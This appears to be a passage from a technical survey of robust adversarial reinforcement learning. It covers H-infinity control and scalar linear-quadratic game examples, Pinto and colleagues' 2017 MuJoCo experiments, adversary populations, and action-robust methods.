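The disturbing player comes from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance instead of a typical one. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) traces the first versions framed as a game to the early 1960s. Progress then stalled until the 1980s, when George Zames recast the problem in terms of frequencies. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) described the disturbance and the control input as the strategies of two opposing players. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2005, twelve years before Pinto and colleagues.

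The theory measures how strongly a controller lets disturbances through. Start the system at rest, apply any disturbance, and divide the resulting total of $Qx^2 + R_u u^2$ by the total of $w^2$. The square root of the largest possible ratio is the H-infinity norm, or worst-case amplification. In one dimension it is

$$g(K) = \frac{|C|\sqrt{Q + R_u K^2}}{1 - |A - BK|}.$$

To keep the amplification below some level $\gamma$, a designer can charge the adversary $\gamma^2$ for each unit of $w^2$ and solve the resulting game. The post *hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018) sets out the argument, which follows a textbook by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard. From rest, the value of the game is zero, so no disturbance can cause more damage than the adversary pays for:

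$$\sum_t \left(Q x_t^2 + R_u u_t^2\right) \;\le\; \gamma^2 \sum_t w_t^2.$$

The designer then lowers $\gamma$ until the game no longer has a solution. A controller with low amplification also tolerates larger errors in the model, including errors that vary over time.

This argument requires the system to start at rest. Mannini and Rawlings allow any starting state and give the disturbance a fixed total budget instead of a penalty. The usual linear controller is then optimal only in a region around the target, and the best policy farther away is nonlinear.

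### A stable controller with no finite worst case

Zhang and colleagues' example has $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$, $C = -0.15$, $Q = 1$, $R_u = 1$ and $R_w = 2.0736 = 1.44^2$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1.44$. With no control or disturbance, the state would grow by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The controller $K = -4.6$ reduces this factor to $A - BK = 0.63$, so the system is stable without disturbances.

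Suppose the controller now stays fixed while the adversary learns, starting from $L = 0$. Its policy raises the multiplier to $0.63 + 0.15L$, and the controller's cost is

$$J(-4.6, L) = \frac{22.16 - 2.0736L^2}{1 - (0.63 + 0.15L)^2}.$$

The cost is 36.7 at $L = 0$, 51.3 at $L = 1$, 103 at $L = 2$ and 513 at $L = 2.4$. At $L = 2.467$ the multiplier reaches 1. The adversary's penalty is then 12.6 per step for each unit of $x^2$, but the controller's loss is 22.2, so the adversary's net gain grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues followed the gradient with a step size of $10^{-10}$, and $L$ still increased until the system became unstable.

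The equation for the adversary's best response reveals the same problem. If $P$ is the worst-case cost from $x = 1$, it must satisfy the Riccati equation

$$P = Q + R_u K^2 + (A - BK)^2\,\frac{R_w P}{R_w - C^2 P}.$$

For $K = -4.6$ this becomes $0.0225P^2 - 1.749P + 45.95 = 0$. The discriminant is about $-1.08$, so the equation has no real solution and the adversary has no best response to learn.

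### Taking advantage of a fixed adversary

With $K = -6.6$, the worst case is finite. The multiplier is $-0.27$, so the state changes sign at every step, and the adversary does most damage by pushing the multiplier towards $-1$. Reaching $-1$ would require $L = -4.87$, where the penalty on the adversary's effort would exceed the controller's loss. The adversary's best response is therefore to stop earlier, at $L = -2.5606$, which raises the controller's cost from 48.1 to 54.1 and leaves the system stable.

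In the alternating scheme, the adversary now stays fixed while the controller learns. Because the adversary plays $w = 2.5606x$, it pays $R_w L^2 = 13.6$ for each unit of $x^2$, and that payment counts in the controller's favour. The net cost on the state is

$$Q - R_w L^2 = 1 - 13.6 = -12.6.$$

The controller now gains 12.6 per unit of $x^2$, before subtracting its control effort, so it benefits from a large state. As $K$ rises from $-6.6$, the controller uses less effort. The state at first decays faster, but once $K$ passes about $-5.15$ it decays increasingly slowly. The controller's cost falls from 54.1 at $K = -6.6$ to 12.5 at $K = -5$, 4.6 at $K = -4$ and $-54$ at $K = -3$. As $K$ approaches $-2.92$, the multiplier approaches 1 and the cost tends to minus infinity. Every step that lowers the cost therefore moves the system towards instability, however small the step. Alternating best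 responses, which cycled in the door game of the previous section, here destabilise the system that the controller is supposed to stabilise.

The controller improves its score only because the adversary keeps pushing in proportion to the state, regardless of the effect on its own payoff. An adversary that could respond to the controller would change its policy.

Even at the equilibrium, $K^* = -5.4957$ and $L^* = 0.8834$, the net cost on the state is $-0.62$. Against this adversary, a controller that did nothing would let the state grow by a factor of 2.83 per step and drive its cost to minus infinity. Bu and colleagues therefore define the equilibrium only over pairs of policies that keep the system stable. Near the equilibrium, however, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of stability, so a learner that starts near the equilibrium and takes small steps keeps the system stable.

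### The robust stability condition and the double-loop algorithm

Zhang and colleagues trace the first failure to the starting controller. To satisfy their *robust stability condition*, a controller must stabilise the system when there is no disturbance, and the Riccati equation must have a solution $P \ge 0$ with $R_w - C^2P > 0$. The inequality means that the adversary's penalty for an extra push is larger than the amount the push adds to the controller's future cost. In one dimension, an equivalent test is whether the amplification $g(K)$ is below $\sqrt{R_w}$, here 1.44.

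The formulas above give the following figures for four controllers, with costs computed from the initial state $x = 1$. The worst-case cost is net of the adversary's own cost.

| Controller | Multiplier $A - BK$ | Amplification $g(K)$ | Cost without disturbance | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K = -4.6$ | 0.63 | 1.91 | 36.7 | Unlimited |
| $K = -5.20$, best with no adversary | 0.36 | 1.24 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
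| $K = -5.50$, equilibrium | 0.23 | 1.08 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| $K = -6.6$ | −0.27 | 1.37 | 48.1 | 54.1 |

Any $K$ between about $-8.22$ and $-3.78$ stabilises the undisturbed system, but only those between about $-6.66$ and $-4.95$ are robustly stable. The ordinary optimum, $K = -5.20$, is already robustly stable. Moving from there to the equilibrium lowers the worst-case cost by 1.5 and raises the undisturbed cost by 0.7, so in this example hardening brings only a modest benefit, with a small loss in undisturbed performance.

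A good start is not enough, since $K = -6.6$ satisfies the condition and alternating training still fails. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the updates as well. Their *double-loop algorithm* works as follows:

1. In the inner loop, train the adversary all the way to its best response $L(K)$ against the current controller, starting from a policy that keeps the system stable, such as $L = 0$.
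2. In the outer loop, move the controller one small step down the gradient of its cost against $L(K)$.
3. Return to the inner loop with the new controller.

Both loops use the *natural gradient*, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for the states the system visits. From $K = -6.6$, the first controller step points in the same direction as in the alternating scheme. But the adversary now responds before the controller moves again, so the controller cannot keep exploiting an outdated adversary. With the largest step the theory allows in each round, $K$ goes from $-6.6$ to $-5.78$, $-5.52$ and then $-5.50$, which is the equilibrium to two decimal places.

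The convergence theorem covers systems of any dimension. If the first controller is robustly stable and the step size is below a bound that depends on the system, every later controller is also robustly stable and the sequence converges to the equilibrium controller. The guaranteed rate is slow, with error proportional to $1/N$ after $N$ outer steps, but convergence is faster near the equilibrium. The proof builds on *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019), by the same authors. Bu and colleagues had independently given a similar leader-and-follower method that uses different assumptions and allows either player to take the outer loop.

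To find a suitable start, Zhang and colleagues take any stabilising controller and adjust it to lower its amplification until it passes the test. When they did this from $K = -4.6$, training converged even with the two players taking single steps in turn. Updating both players simultaneously also worked in most of their simulations from a robustly stable start. They have no proof for these simpler schemes, and some versions with several adversary steps per round failed from such a start.

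Later work relaxed the need for exact calculations. Cui and Jiang (2022) proved that a related double-loop method converges at an exponential rate and tolerates disturbances during learning. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) presents a method that estimates the unknown dynamics from data and selects only models for which it can certify a stabilising pair of policies. Its guarantee assumes that the data keep exciting every part of the system's behaviour, and the paper tests the method in numerical simulations.

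### Neural policies and the reviewers' reservations

Alternating training is not guaranteed to preserve stability in general, because it fails in the scalar example even with perfect information. The example does not show how often neural networks fail in this way. Pinto and colleagues capped the adversary's force instead of penalising it, so their hopper could not benefit from its opponent's effort as the controller with $K = -6.6$ did. The first failure, in which the adversary overwhelms a barely stable controller, has a closer counterpart in neural network training. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that too strong an adversary can destabilise training and even reduce robustness, and several later methods limit the adversary's strength.

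The convergence theorem is harder to carry over to neural networks. It relies on every stable pair of policies with zero gradients being an equilibrium, which is true of the linear quadratic game under standard conditions but is not assured for neural networks. These networks also usually start from random weights, and no simple formula gives the amplification of a walking robot controlled by such a network. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies the H-infinity game to a quadrotor and notes that the game's solution and the H-infinity controller coincide only under special conditions, such as linearity. A linear model can still be useful near an operating point if $w$ represents the modelling error, but the guarantee holds only while that error remains small relative to the state and the control effort.

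The four NeurIPS 2020 reviews published with the paper raise some of the same doubts. One reviewer observed that globally linear dynamics are rare, and asked why a designer who knows the matrices would not use classical robust control. The paper partly answers this by showing that a learner can estimate both the gradients and the amplification from data. Another reviewer had almost never seen the linear quadratic regulator used in practice, and regretted that the analysis assumes the controller observes the full state. The authors' reply did not change that reviewer's score.

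A third reviewer thought the method was a small extension of earlier work and its guaranteed rate was too slow, since the faster variant needs a model of the system. The authors' explanation of what was new convinced this reviewer, who raised the score by one. The fourth wanted assumptions about $A$, $B$ and $C$ rather than about the starting controller. The authors replied that their assumption was weaker and cited a textbook chapter, but the reviewer could not find the argument there and remained slightly negative. The NeurIPS area chair acknowledged the concerns about novelty but accepted the paper for exposing the instabilities and addressing them in the linear case.

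## Simulated robots trained against an adversary that applies forces

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots to balance, swim, hop and walk while a second network pushed on their bodies. They called the method robust adversarial reinforcement learning and tested it by experiment rather than by proof. It extends a method that two researchers in Japan had developed with a pendulum.

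### The pendulum and its disturber

A controller that learns in a model of the world also learns the model's mistakes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) treats these mistakes as disturbances. If a real pendulum moves differently from the model, one can assume the model is correct and attribute the difference to a force pushing the pendulum. Random noise represents such forces poorly because modelling errors follow a pattern. A pendulum that is heavier than expected deviates in the same way every time it passes through the same position. Morimoto and Doya therefore borrowed the idea of a worst-case disturbance from H-infinity control and trained a second learner to find it.

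At each moment their controller receives

$$q = r(x, u) + \gamma^2 w^2,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $w$ is the disturbance and $\gamma$ is the robustness level of H-infinity control rather than a discount. The controller tries to make the total of $q$ large and the disturber tries to make it small, so the disturber pays for its pushes, as in the previous section.

One version of the method trains a critic, an actor (the controller) and a disturber. The critic estimates the future reward from each state, while the actor and disturber each add some random variation to their actions. When the result is better than the critic's estimate, the actor shifts its policy towards the variation it just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own. When the result is worse, each does the opposite. Morimoto and Doya found that both policies came close to the exact solution of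 the Riccati equation near the upright position, where a pendulum is almost linear. Training had started from a controller that already stabilised the pendulum.

Their harder test was to swing the pendulum up from below. For this they calculated both players' actions from the slope of the critic's estimate and a learned model of how forces act on the pendulum. They trained with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. A standard controller also learned the task and needed fewer swings than the robust one. When they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller could swing the pendulum up. The 2005 article adds a second task, in which the pendulum hangs from a moving cart.

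### Simulator errors as forces

Pinto and colleagues applied the same reasoning to larger bodies. Higher friction, for example, amounts to extra forces at the points of contact, directed against the motion. A wrong mass can be translated in the same way. Suppose a robot's real torso is heavier than the simulated one by $\Delta m$ and accelerates at $a$. The simulated torso would follow the same path if an extra force

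$$F_{\text{extra}} = \Delta m\,(g - a)$$

acted on it, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and points downwards. One missing kilogram is equivalent to a downward pull of 9.8 newtons while the torso moves at constant speed, and to a pull of 14.8 newtons while it accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared.

A robot that can handle every force within some range can handle any modelling error that those forces could imitate. But forces can imitate an error only if they act in the right place. The hopper's adversary pushes only on the foot, so it cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. Pinto and colleagues hypothesised that robustness to pushes would carry over to such changes anyway.

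Pinto and colleagues saw two obstacles to training a robot without an adversary. Nobody can list every way a simulator may differ from reality, and there are too many possible disturbances to try them all. An adversary that gains whatever the protagonist loses concentrates on the harmful disturbances. The researchers compared this to hard-example mining, the practice of training an image classifier on the pictures it gets wrong.

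They also used the adversary to build in knowledge about the task. An adversary with the same controls as the robot would be like a driving instructor fighting a student for control of a dual-control car. In a simulator, a designer can instead let the adversary push directly on a known weak point, or change the friction or mass during a run. These are the "super-powers" mentioned earlier. In the experiments, the adversaries used only forces.

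### The link to the worst share of outcomes

Let $\rho$ be a policy's expected return under one particular transition rule, such as one value of the floor's friction. A designer who is unsure of the rule could maximise the average of $\rho$ over all the rules considered possible. Pinto and colleagues preferred to look at the worst outcomes only:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{RC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right].$$

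$Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes fall. The average over these worst outcomes is the conditional value at risk.

In an example with ten equally likely floors, one policy earns 100 on eight of them and 10 on the two most slippery, while another earns 75 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 82 against 75. With $\alpha = 0.2$, only the two worst floors count, so the second policy scores higher, 75 against 10.

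Optimising this quantity directly requires finding the worst share of outcomes. An earlier method, EPOpt, runs the robot with many different masses and frictions and keeps the worst runs. Pinto and colleagues let the adversary produce bad runs instead, and replaced $\alpha$ with the adversary's maximum force. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller, worse share of outcomes. This correspondence is informal, because they did not derive a value of $\alpha$ from a given force, and the objective they trained on was the minimax return.

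### The alternating algorithm

The two networks start with random parameters, $\theta^\mu_0$ for the protagonist and $\theta^\nu_0$ for the adversary. Training consists of $N_{\text{iter}}$ rounds, and each round has the following steps:

1. Carry over the protagonist's parameters from the previous round and freeze the adversary.
2. Run both policies together in the simulator for $N_{\text{traj}}$ trajectories. At every time step both networks receive the same state, both act, and the simulator returns a reward $r$.
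3. From each time step, keep the state, the protagonist's action and $r$. Use these records to update the protagonist with TRPO.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the protagonist has had $N_\mu$ updates.
5. Freeze the protagonist and carry over the adversary's parameters from the previous round.
6. Run new trajectories with the updated protagonist. Keep the state, the adversary's action and $-r$, and use them to update the adversary with TRPO.
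7. Repeat step 6 until the adversary has had $N_\nu$ updates.

One player is always frozen, so each half of a round is an ordinary one-player problem, and a designer could replace TRPO with another algorithm. The protagonist first faces an untrained adversary that pushes it arbitrarily, but in every later round the adversary has just trained against the protagonist's current policy.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trace the alternating training to fictitious play, a procedure from game theory that often works well but isn't guaranteed to converge. In fictitious play, each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far, whereas here each trains only against the opponent's latest version. The previous section showed that this kind of alternation can destabilise even a linear system.

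Training the two players in turn also takes many simulated episodes, since each player learns only from its own batch. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, updated both players from every batch, which can halve the number of episodes.

### Six bodies and their adversaries

The robots come from a standard set of tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Pinto and colleagues first reported five tasks and added a sixth, the four-legged Ant, in the published conference version.

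| Task | Body | What the adversary controls | Best score, ordinary training | Best score, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole on a cart | 2D force on the centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Two legs and a torso, six joints | 2D forces on the torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Three links in a thick fluid, two joints | 3D force on the centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
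| Hopper | One leg, three joints | 2D force on the foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | Two legs, six joints | 2D forces on both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | Four legs, eight joints | 2D forces on all four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

The baseline was TRPO with no adversary. All the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Both methods trained for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. Because results depend heavily on chance, Pinto and colleagues repeated the training with 50 random seeds for each task.

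The adversary learns forces that make physical sense. If the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. If the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart must then speed up to stay under the pole, and may run out of track. A push in the opposite direction would do less harm, because the cart could slow down. The hopper's adversary pushes horizontally while the foot is in the air. When the foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the foot's grip.

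Gu and colleagues saw something similar in a pendulum that had to swing up and stay upright. Their adversary sometimes pushed in the same direction as the protagonist, which made the pendulum swing past the top and fall on the other side.

### Scores without disturbances

Each score in the table is from the best of the 50 policies, tested without an adversary. Adversarial training raised the score by 8% on Walker2d, 7% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Ant, and lowered it by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. The pendulum task was too easy to show a difference between the methods.

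A best-of-50 score leaves out the runs that failed, and on hard tasks such as Walker2d only a small fraction of runs produced a stable walk. Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when scores are averaged over all the policies. Its mean was higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, including the two tasks on which its best policy was slightly worse. It also considerably reduced the spread between runs on Hopper. This reliability may matter more than a slightly higher best score to a designer who can do only a few training runs.

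A robot trained under attack does better than the baseline even when nobody attacks it. This is surprising, because a robust policy cannot beat the best policy for undisturbed conditions, and in the linear example of the previous section hardening slightly raised the undisturbed cost. The baseline networks must therefore have fallen short of the best possible undisturbed performance. A plausible explanation is that the pushes bring the robot into states it would otherwise rarely visit, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also reports that training with adversaries improved performance without any disturbance.

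### Tests with a new adversary and a changed body

To measure robustness to pushes, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy, including the baselines, and trained a new adversary against it. They then ranked each method's policies from worst to best. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their reward than the baselines did. This test is stricter than replaying the old pushes, because the new adversary can learn to exploit weaknesses in the particular policy it faces.

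However, the test resembled the protagonist's training. Pinto and colleagues attributed the result to the protagonist having trained against similar adversaries, while the baseline policies had never been pushed. Later tests found that agents trained this way could still be exploited.

The tests with changed mass and friction come closer to the original purpose. The policies trained with one fixed set of values, such as a torso mass of 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper, and were then tested with other values and no further training. HalfCheetah's torso mass ranged from about 3 to 8, and the pendulum's mass rose from 4.89 to as much as 250, about fifty times the training value. When mass changed, the adversarially trained policies kept their rewards better than the baseline on all four bodies. They also coped better with changed friction, which made the baseline's rewards fall sharply.

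Pinto and colleagues then changed both quantities together for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the adversarially trained policies earned more reward for most combinations. They left Swimmer and Ant out of the mass test because changing the mass hardly affects either.

These results support the hypothesis that training against forces also helps a policy cope with other simulator errors, because the adversary never changed a mass or a friction coefficient. On Hopper and Walker2d, it never touched the torso, whose mass was changed in testing. More recent evidence is mixed. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust methods, including this one, across 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. Robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do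 well.

The 2017 experiments also lack two useful comparisons. The baseline trained with a single mass, a single friction and no pushes. Domain randomization, which varies the masses and frictions during training, would have been a stronger baseline. So would training with random forces, which would have shown whether the adversary needs to learn. Pinto and colleagues argued for a learned adversary over a random one but did not test the two against each other. *Taming the Adversary* compared them on a double pendulum in 2026. Training with random forces gave lower average costs than the 2017 method when the test force was weak, and higher costs when it was strong.

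### Choosing the force limit

The adversary's reward includes no penalty for applying force, so only the limit on the force restrains it. Suppose a robot can push a crate with up to 10 newtons, and the adversary can push back. If the adversary's limit is 1 newton, almost any policy that worked before still works, and the robot learns little. At 6 newtons, the robot has to use most of its strength effectively. At 12 newtons, the adversary can keep the crate from reaching its target. Every policy then fails, and the training algorithm has no successes to reinforce.

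Training can become unstable before the task becomes impossible. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces heavily bias the sampled experience, because the protagonist sees little besides failure. A fixed limit on the forces is also harsher early in training, when the robot can barely stand, than later. *Taming the Adversary* points out that the adversary may learn faster than the protagonist and overwhelm it.

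Morimoto and Doya penalize the disturber for the force it applies instead of limiting that force. The penalty connects the method to the guarantees of H-infinity control, but its weight $\gamma^2$ has no obvious everyday meaning. A limit in newtons is easier to interpret, and an engineer can compare it with the gusts or bumps a robot is likely to meet.

Researchers mostly choose the limit on the adversary's force by trial and error. Pinto and colleagues' paper gives no values for its six tasks. In Pinto's released example code for the pendulum, the user sets the maximum force to 6 by hand. *Taming the Adversary* uses 2.5 for a single pendulum and 5 for a double one. Gu and colleagues adjusted the limit until the adversary gave the protagonist enough trouble to learn from but still let it reach its usual performance. For future work, they proposed raising the limit gradually.

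Two later methods vary the difficulty automatically. Reddi and colleagues start with an adversary that acts at random and make its choices more purposeful as the protagonist improves. Schott and colleagues adjust the adversary's strength to each state. They argue that a fixed strength is often too destructive and that randomly drawn strengths spread the training too thinly.

### From altered simulators to real machines and opponents

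All of the 2017 tests took place in a simulator. Changing a torso's mass tests whether a policy depends too closely on one value of that mass, but the rest of the simulation stays the same. A real robot also has delays, worn gears and imperfect sensors, and a push on the foot imitates some of these poorly. The experiments therefore show that policies can transfer from one simulated body to another, but not whether they transfer to hardware.

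Gu and colleagues tested adversarial training on a real pendulum, a 271-gram aluminium rod that swung between two motors, one controlled by the protagonist and the other by the adversary. After 1,500 episodes in simulation, the policy needed about 300 more on the real pendulum. The researchers then fixed weights of 20 to 80 grams to the end of the rod. Without a weight, adversarial and ordinary training performed about equally well. As the weight increased, the ordinary policy soon failed, while the adversarially trained one earned much higher rewards on average. The adversarially trained policy also recovered faster from a sudden push. This is good evidence that the robustness exists outside a simulator, but only for a machine with one joint, and only after further training on that machine.

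Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, report that alternating adversarial training made a real Unitree G1 humanoid steadier on difficult terrain and in fast whole-body movements. Their adversary alters the robot's sensor readings and actions instead of pushing on its body, as the adversary of Pinto and colleagues (2017) did. It is also penalized for every time step at which it attacks, because constant attacks taught the robot to move too cautiously. The two players' rewards are also not exact opposites. The result is encouraging for adversarial training on hardware, but it does not test Pinto and colleagues' method.

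None of the six tasks has a second player. As explained for the hopper, high rewards under pushes do not indicate how a robot would fare against an opponent.

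## Retests and repairs of training against disturbances

In the 2017 experiments, each robot trained against one adversary. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that such a robot may learn to handle only that adversary. They ran the same training from several random seeds, producing an agent and an adversary in each run, and then swapped the adversaries between runs. The agents scored well against their own adversaries but very poorly against those from other runs.

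All the adversaries had the same powers and limits, so a robust agent should have coped with any of them. The reward at the end of training did not reveal the weakness, because it measured each agent only against the adversary it had trained with. The swapped adversaries had not trained against the agents they beat, so a true best response could have done even more damage.

Agents trained against three adversaries kept their scores when they faced the three adversaries from another run. This result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because each score is an average over those three adversaries and can hide one that does serious harm. Weak adversaries would also produce good scores. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore relied on separate tests with altered bodies to show that the agents were robust.

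### How one adversary teaches a bad habit

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the failure with the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. Suppose the wind has a force of 1, the robot chooses its own sideways force, and its loss at each step is the square of the net sideways force.

| Robot's habit | Loss in a north wind | Loss with no wind | Loss in a south wind |
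|---|---|---|---|
| Push north with force 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| No sideways push | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot trained only in a north wind learns to push north, which works perfectly in training. When the wind stops, the same push moves the robot off course, and a south wind moves it even further. If the adversary switches to a south wind during training, the robot can learn to push south instead, but it then goes off course when the wind stops or blows from the north. A robot that faces each wind in half of its episodes does best with no sideways push, because its average loss is then 1, compared with 2 if it always pushes north or always pushes south.

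Randomness in the adversary's policy does not solve this. The usual policy network for continuous control outputs an average action and a spread, and a new action is drawn around that average at every step. The robot can still counteract the average if the spread is small. If the spread is large, the gusts mostly cancel each other, and the robot never experiences a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side. Over 100 steps, gusts of force 1 in random directions typically add up to a total push of about 10, whereas a steady wind of the same force adds up to 100.

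The adversary needs to choose a direction at random and keep to it for the whole episode. Two adversaries that always choose opposite directions achieve this if the robot meets one of them per episode. A single adversary might also manage it if its input included a random signal, such as a coin toss at the start of the episode. Vinitsky and colleagues raise that possibility but leave it open.

### Adversary populations and domain randomization

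Their method starts with several adversary networks, each with different random weights. In each episode, the agent faces one of them, chosen with equal probability. The agent learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from its own episodes and receives the negative of the agent's reward. The method doesn't force the adversaries to differ, but if the agent becomes too specialised against one, another can gain by attacking from a different direction.

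Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant with ten seeds each. The adversary could add up to 0.25 to the effort at each joint, while the agent's limit was 1. They then removed the adversaries and tested the agents on eight held-out versions of each body, in which some parts had unusually high friction and others unusually low. These are the mean rewards.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
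|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Domain randomization | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

The population of adversaries made a large difference on Hopper and a moderate one on HalfCheetah. On Ant, adversaries raised the reward by 10% to 13%, and their number hardly mattered. Hopper's results peaked at three adversaries and then generally declined. This may be because every run used the same total amount of simulation, so each member of a larger population had less experience.

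Training with one adversary gave better results than training with none in all three columns. The evidence against using only one comes from the swap test and from the validation tests, which changed the torso's mass and the overall friction. In the validation tests, Hopper's mean reward was 1182 with no adversary, 1094 with one and 2039 with three.

This conflicts with the 2017 results, in which a single adversary helped Hopper cope with changes of this kind. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because the adversaries had different controls. Pinto and colleagues chose by hand which body parts their adversary could push, whereas the 2020 adversary altered the efforts at the joints.

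Domain randomization was the best method on Hopper and Ant, but it had a considerable advantage because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the validation tests used. It still fell far below ordinary training on HalfCheetah, where the agent had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of its performance in other conditions. Domain randomization maximises an average, so a large gain in one part of the range can outweigh losses elsewhere. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, domain randomization became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

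A designer who uses domain randomization must therefore know what will vary and choose the range carefully. With adversarial training, the designer seems to need only a limit on the disturbance. But Vinitsky and colleagues used the validation tests to choose their training settings, so their adversarial agents also benefited from some knowledge of the changes they would face.

In 2026, *Taming the Adversary* compared the two approaches on a single pendulum on a cart, scoring each by its average cost. With the hardest combination of masses, domain randomization had a cost of 11.8, against 21.9 for the 2017 method and 19.4 for ordinary training. Under a strong constant push the order reversed, and domain randomization had a cost of 53.6, against 28.5 for the 2017 method and 28.8 for ordinary training. Varying the masses in training had prepared the controller for new masses but made it worse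 at handling forces.

### Adversaries that alter the agent's actions

The adversary in the population experiments acted through the robot's own motors, an idea from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019). The paper defines two such adversaries. The first blends its action $a'$ with the agent's action $a$, so the robot executes $(1-\delta)a + \delta a'$. Kamalaruban and colleagues later adopted this version. With $\delta = 0.1$ and efforts between $-1$ and $1$, an agent that chooses an effort of 1 gets at least 0.8. The second adversary replaces the agent's action entirely with a small probability $\rho$ at each step. Tessler and colleagues compare the blend to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier body, and the replacement to a sudden push.

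The takeover version is easier to solve. At any step either the agent or the adversary acts, never both, so the value of a state is

$$V(s) = (1-\rho)\max_a Q(s,a) + \rho \min_{a} Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for the executed action plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent picks the best action and the adversary the worst, and neither has a reason to randomise. For finitely many states, Tessler and colleagues prove that a simple alternating method converges to the equilibrium value, with the error shrinking by at least the factor $\gamma$ in each round. The takeover game is also a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. A takeover can change the probability of any event at the next step by at most $\rho$, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates the set to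 those that bound this kind of change directly.

In the blended version, the agent may have to randomise. Suppose the reward is the square of a motor's executed speed, so fast movement in either direction is good. If the agent always chooses $a = 1$, the adversary chooses $-1$, the executed speed is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead chooses $1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, the adversary cannot reliably oppose its choice. The average reward is then $0.81 + 0.01a'^2$, which is never below 0.81. An algorithm that searches for a single deterministic policy cannot find this randomised policy.

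An adversary that only changes the commands to the motors does not need control over the simulator's physics. Its main limitation is that it can act only through those motors. On a pendulum mounted on a cart, it can move the cart in the wrong direction but cannot push the pole. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that such an adversary cannot imitate many changes in mass and friction, perhaps including those in their own tests.

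Tessler and colleagues reported better performance in several MuJoCo tasks, even without disturbances, but later tests were less favourable. On the single pendulum in *Taming the Adversary*, the takeover and blended versions had undisturbed costs of 4.2 and 8.2, against 0.6 for both ordinary training and training with forces on the pole. They also did worse than training with forces under the strong push. They had one clear success on the double pendulum, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, where the takeover version had a cost of 1.7, against 6.8 for the 2017 method.

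### Training that settles on a poor solution

One of the small examples in which Kamalaruban and colleagues saw gradient training miss the equilibrium is a game where each player picks one number between $-2$ and $2$. The protagonist picks $\theta$ to maximise, and the adversary picks $\omega$ to minimise,

$$f(\theta, \omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega.$$

The equilibrium is $(0,0)$, with a value of 0, but both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$. If the players start at $\theta = \omega = 1$ and follow their gradients in very small steps, they stop near $\theta = 1.37$ and $\omega = 0.37$. The protagonist's score there is $-0.25$, although it could guarantee 0 by choosing $\theta = 0$. Its choice is the worst one available against that adversary. The slope of its payoff curve is zero at this minimum, as it would be at a maximum, and the protagonist reached it because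 the adversary's moves kept changing the curve.

Their remedy, called Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every gradient step. The noise can move the players away from such a point. In effect, the method samples from a distribution over policies instead of searching for a single best one. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that in this game the noisy steps move towards the equilibrium on average. They also report better results than plain gradient methods on several MuJoCo bodies with the blended action adversary.

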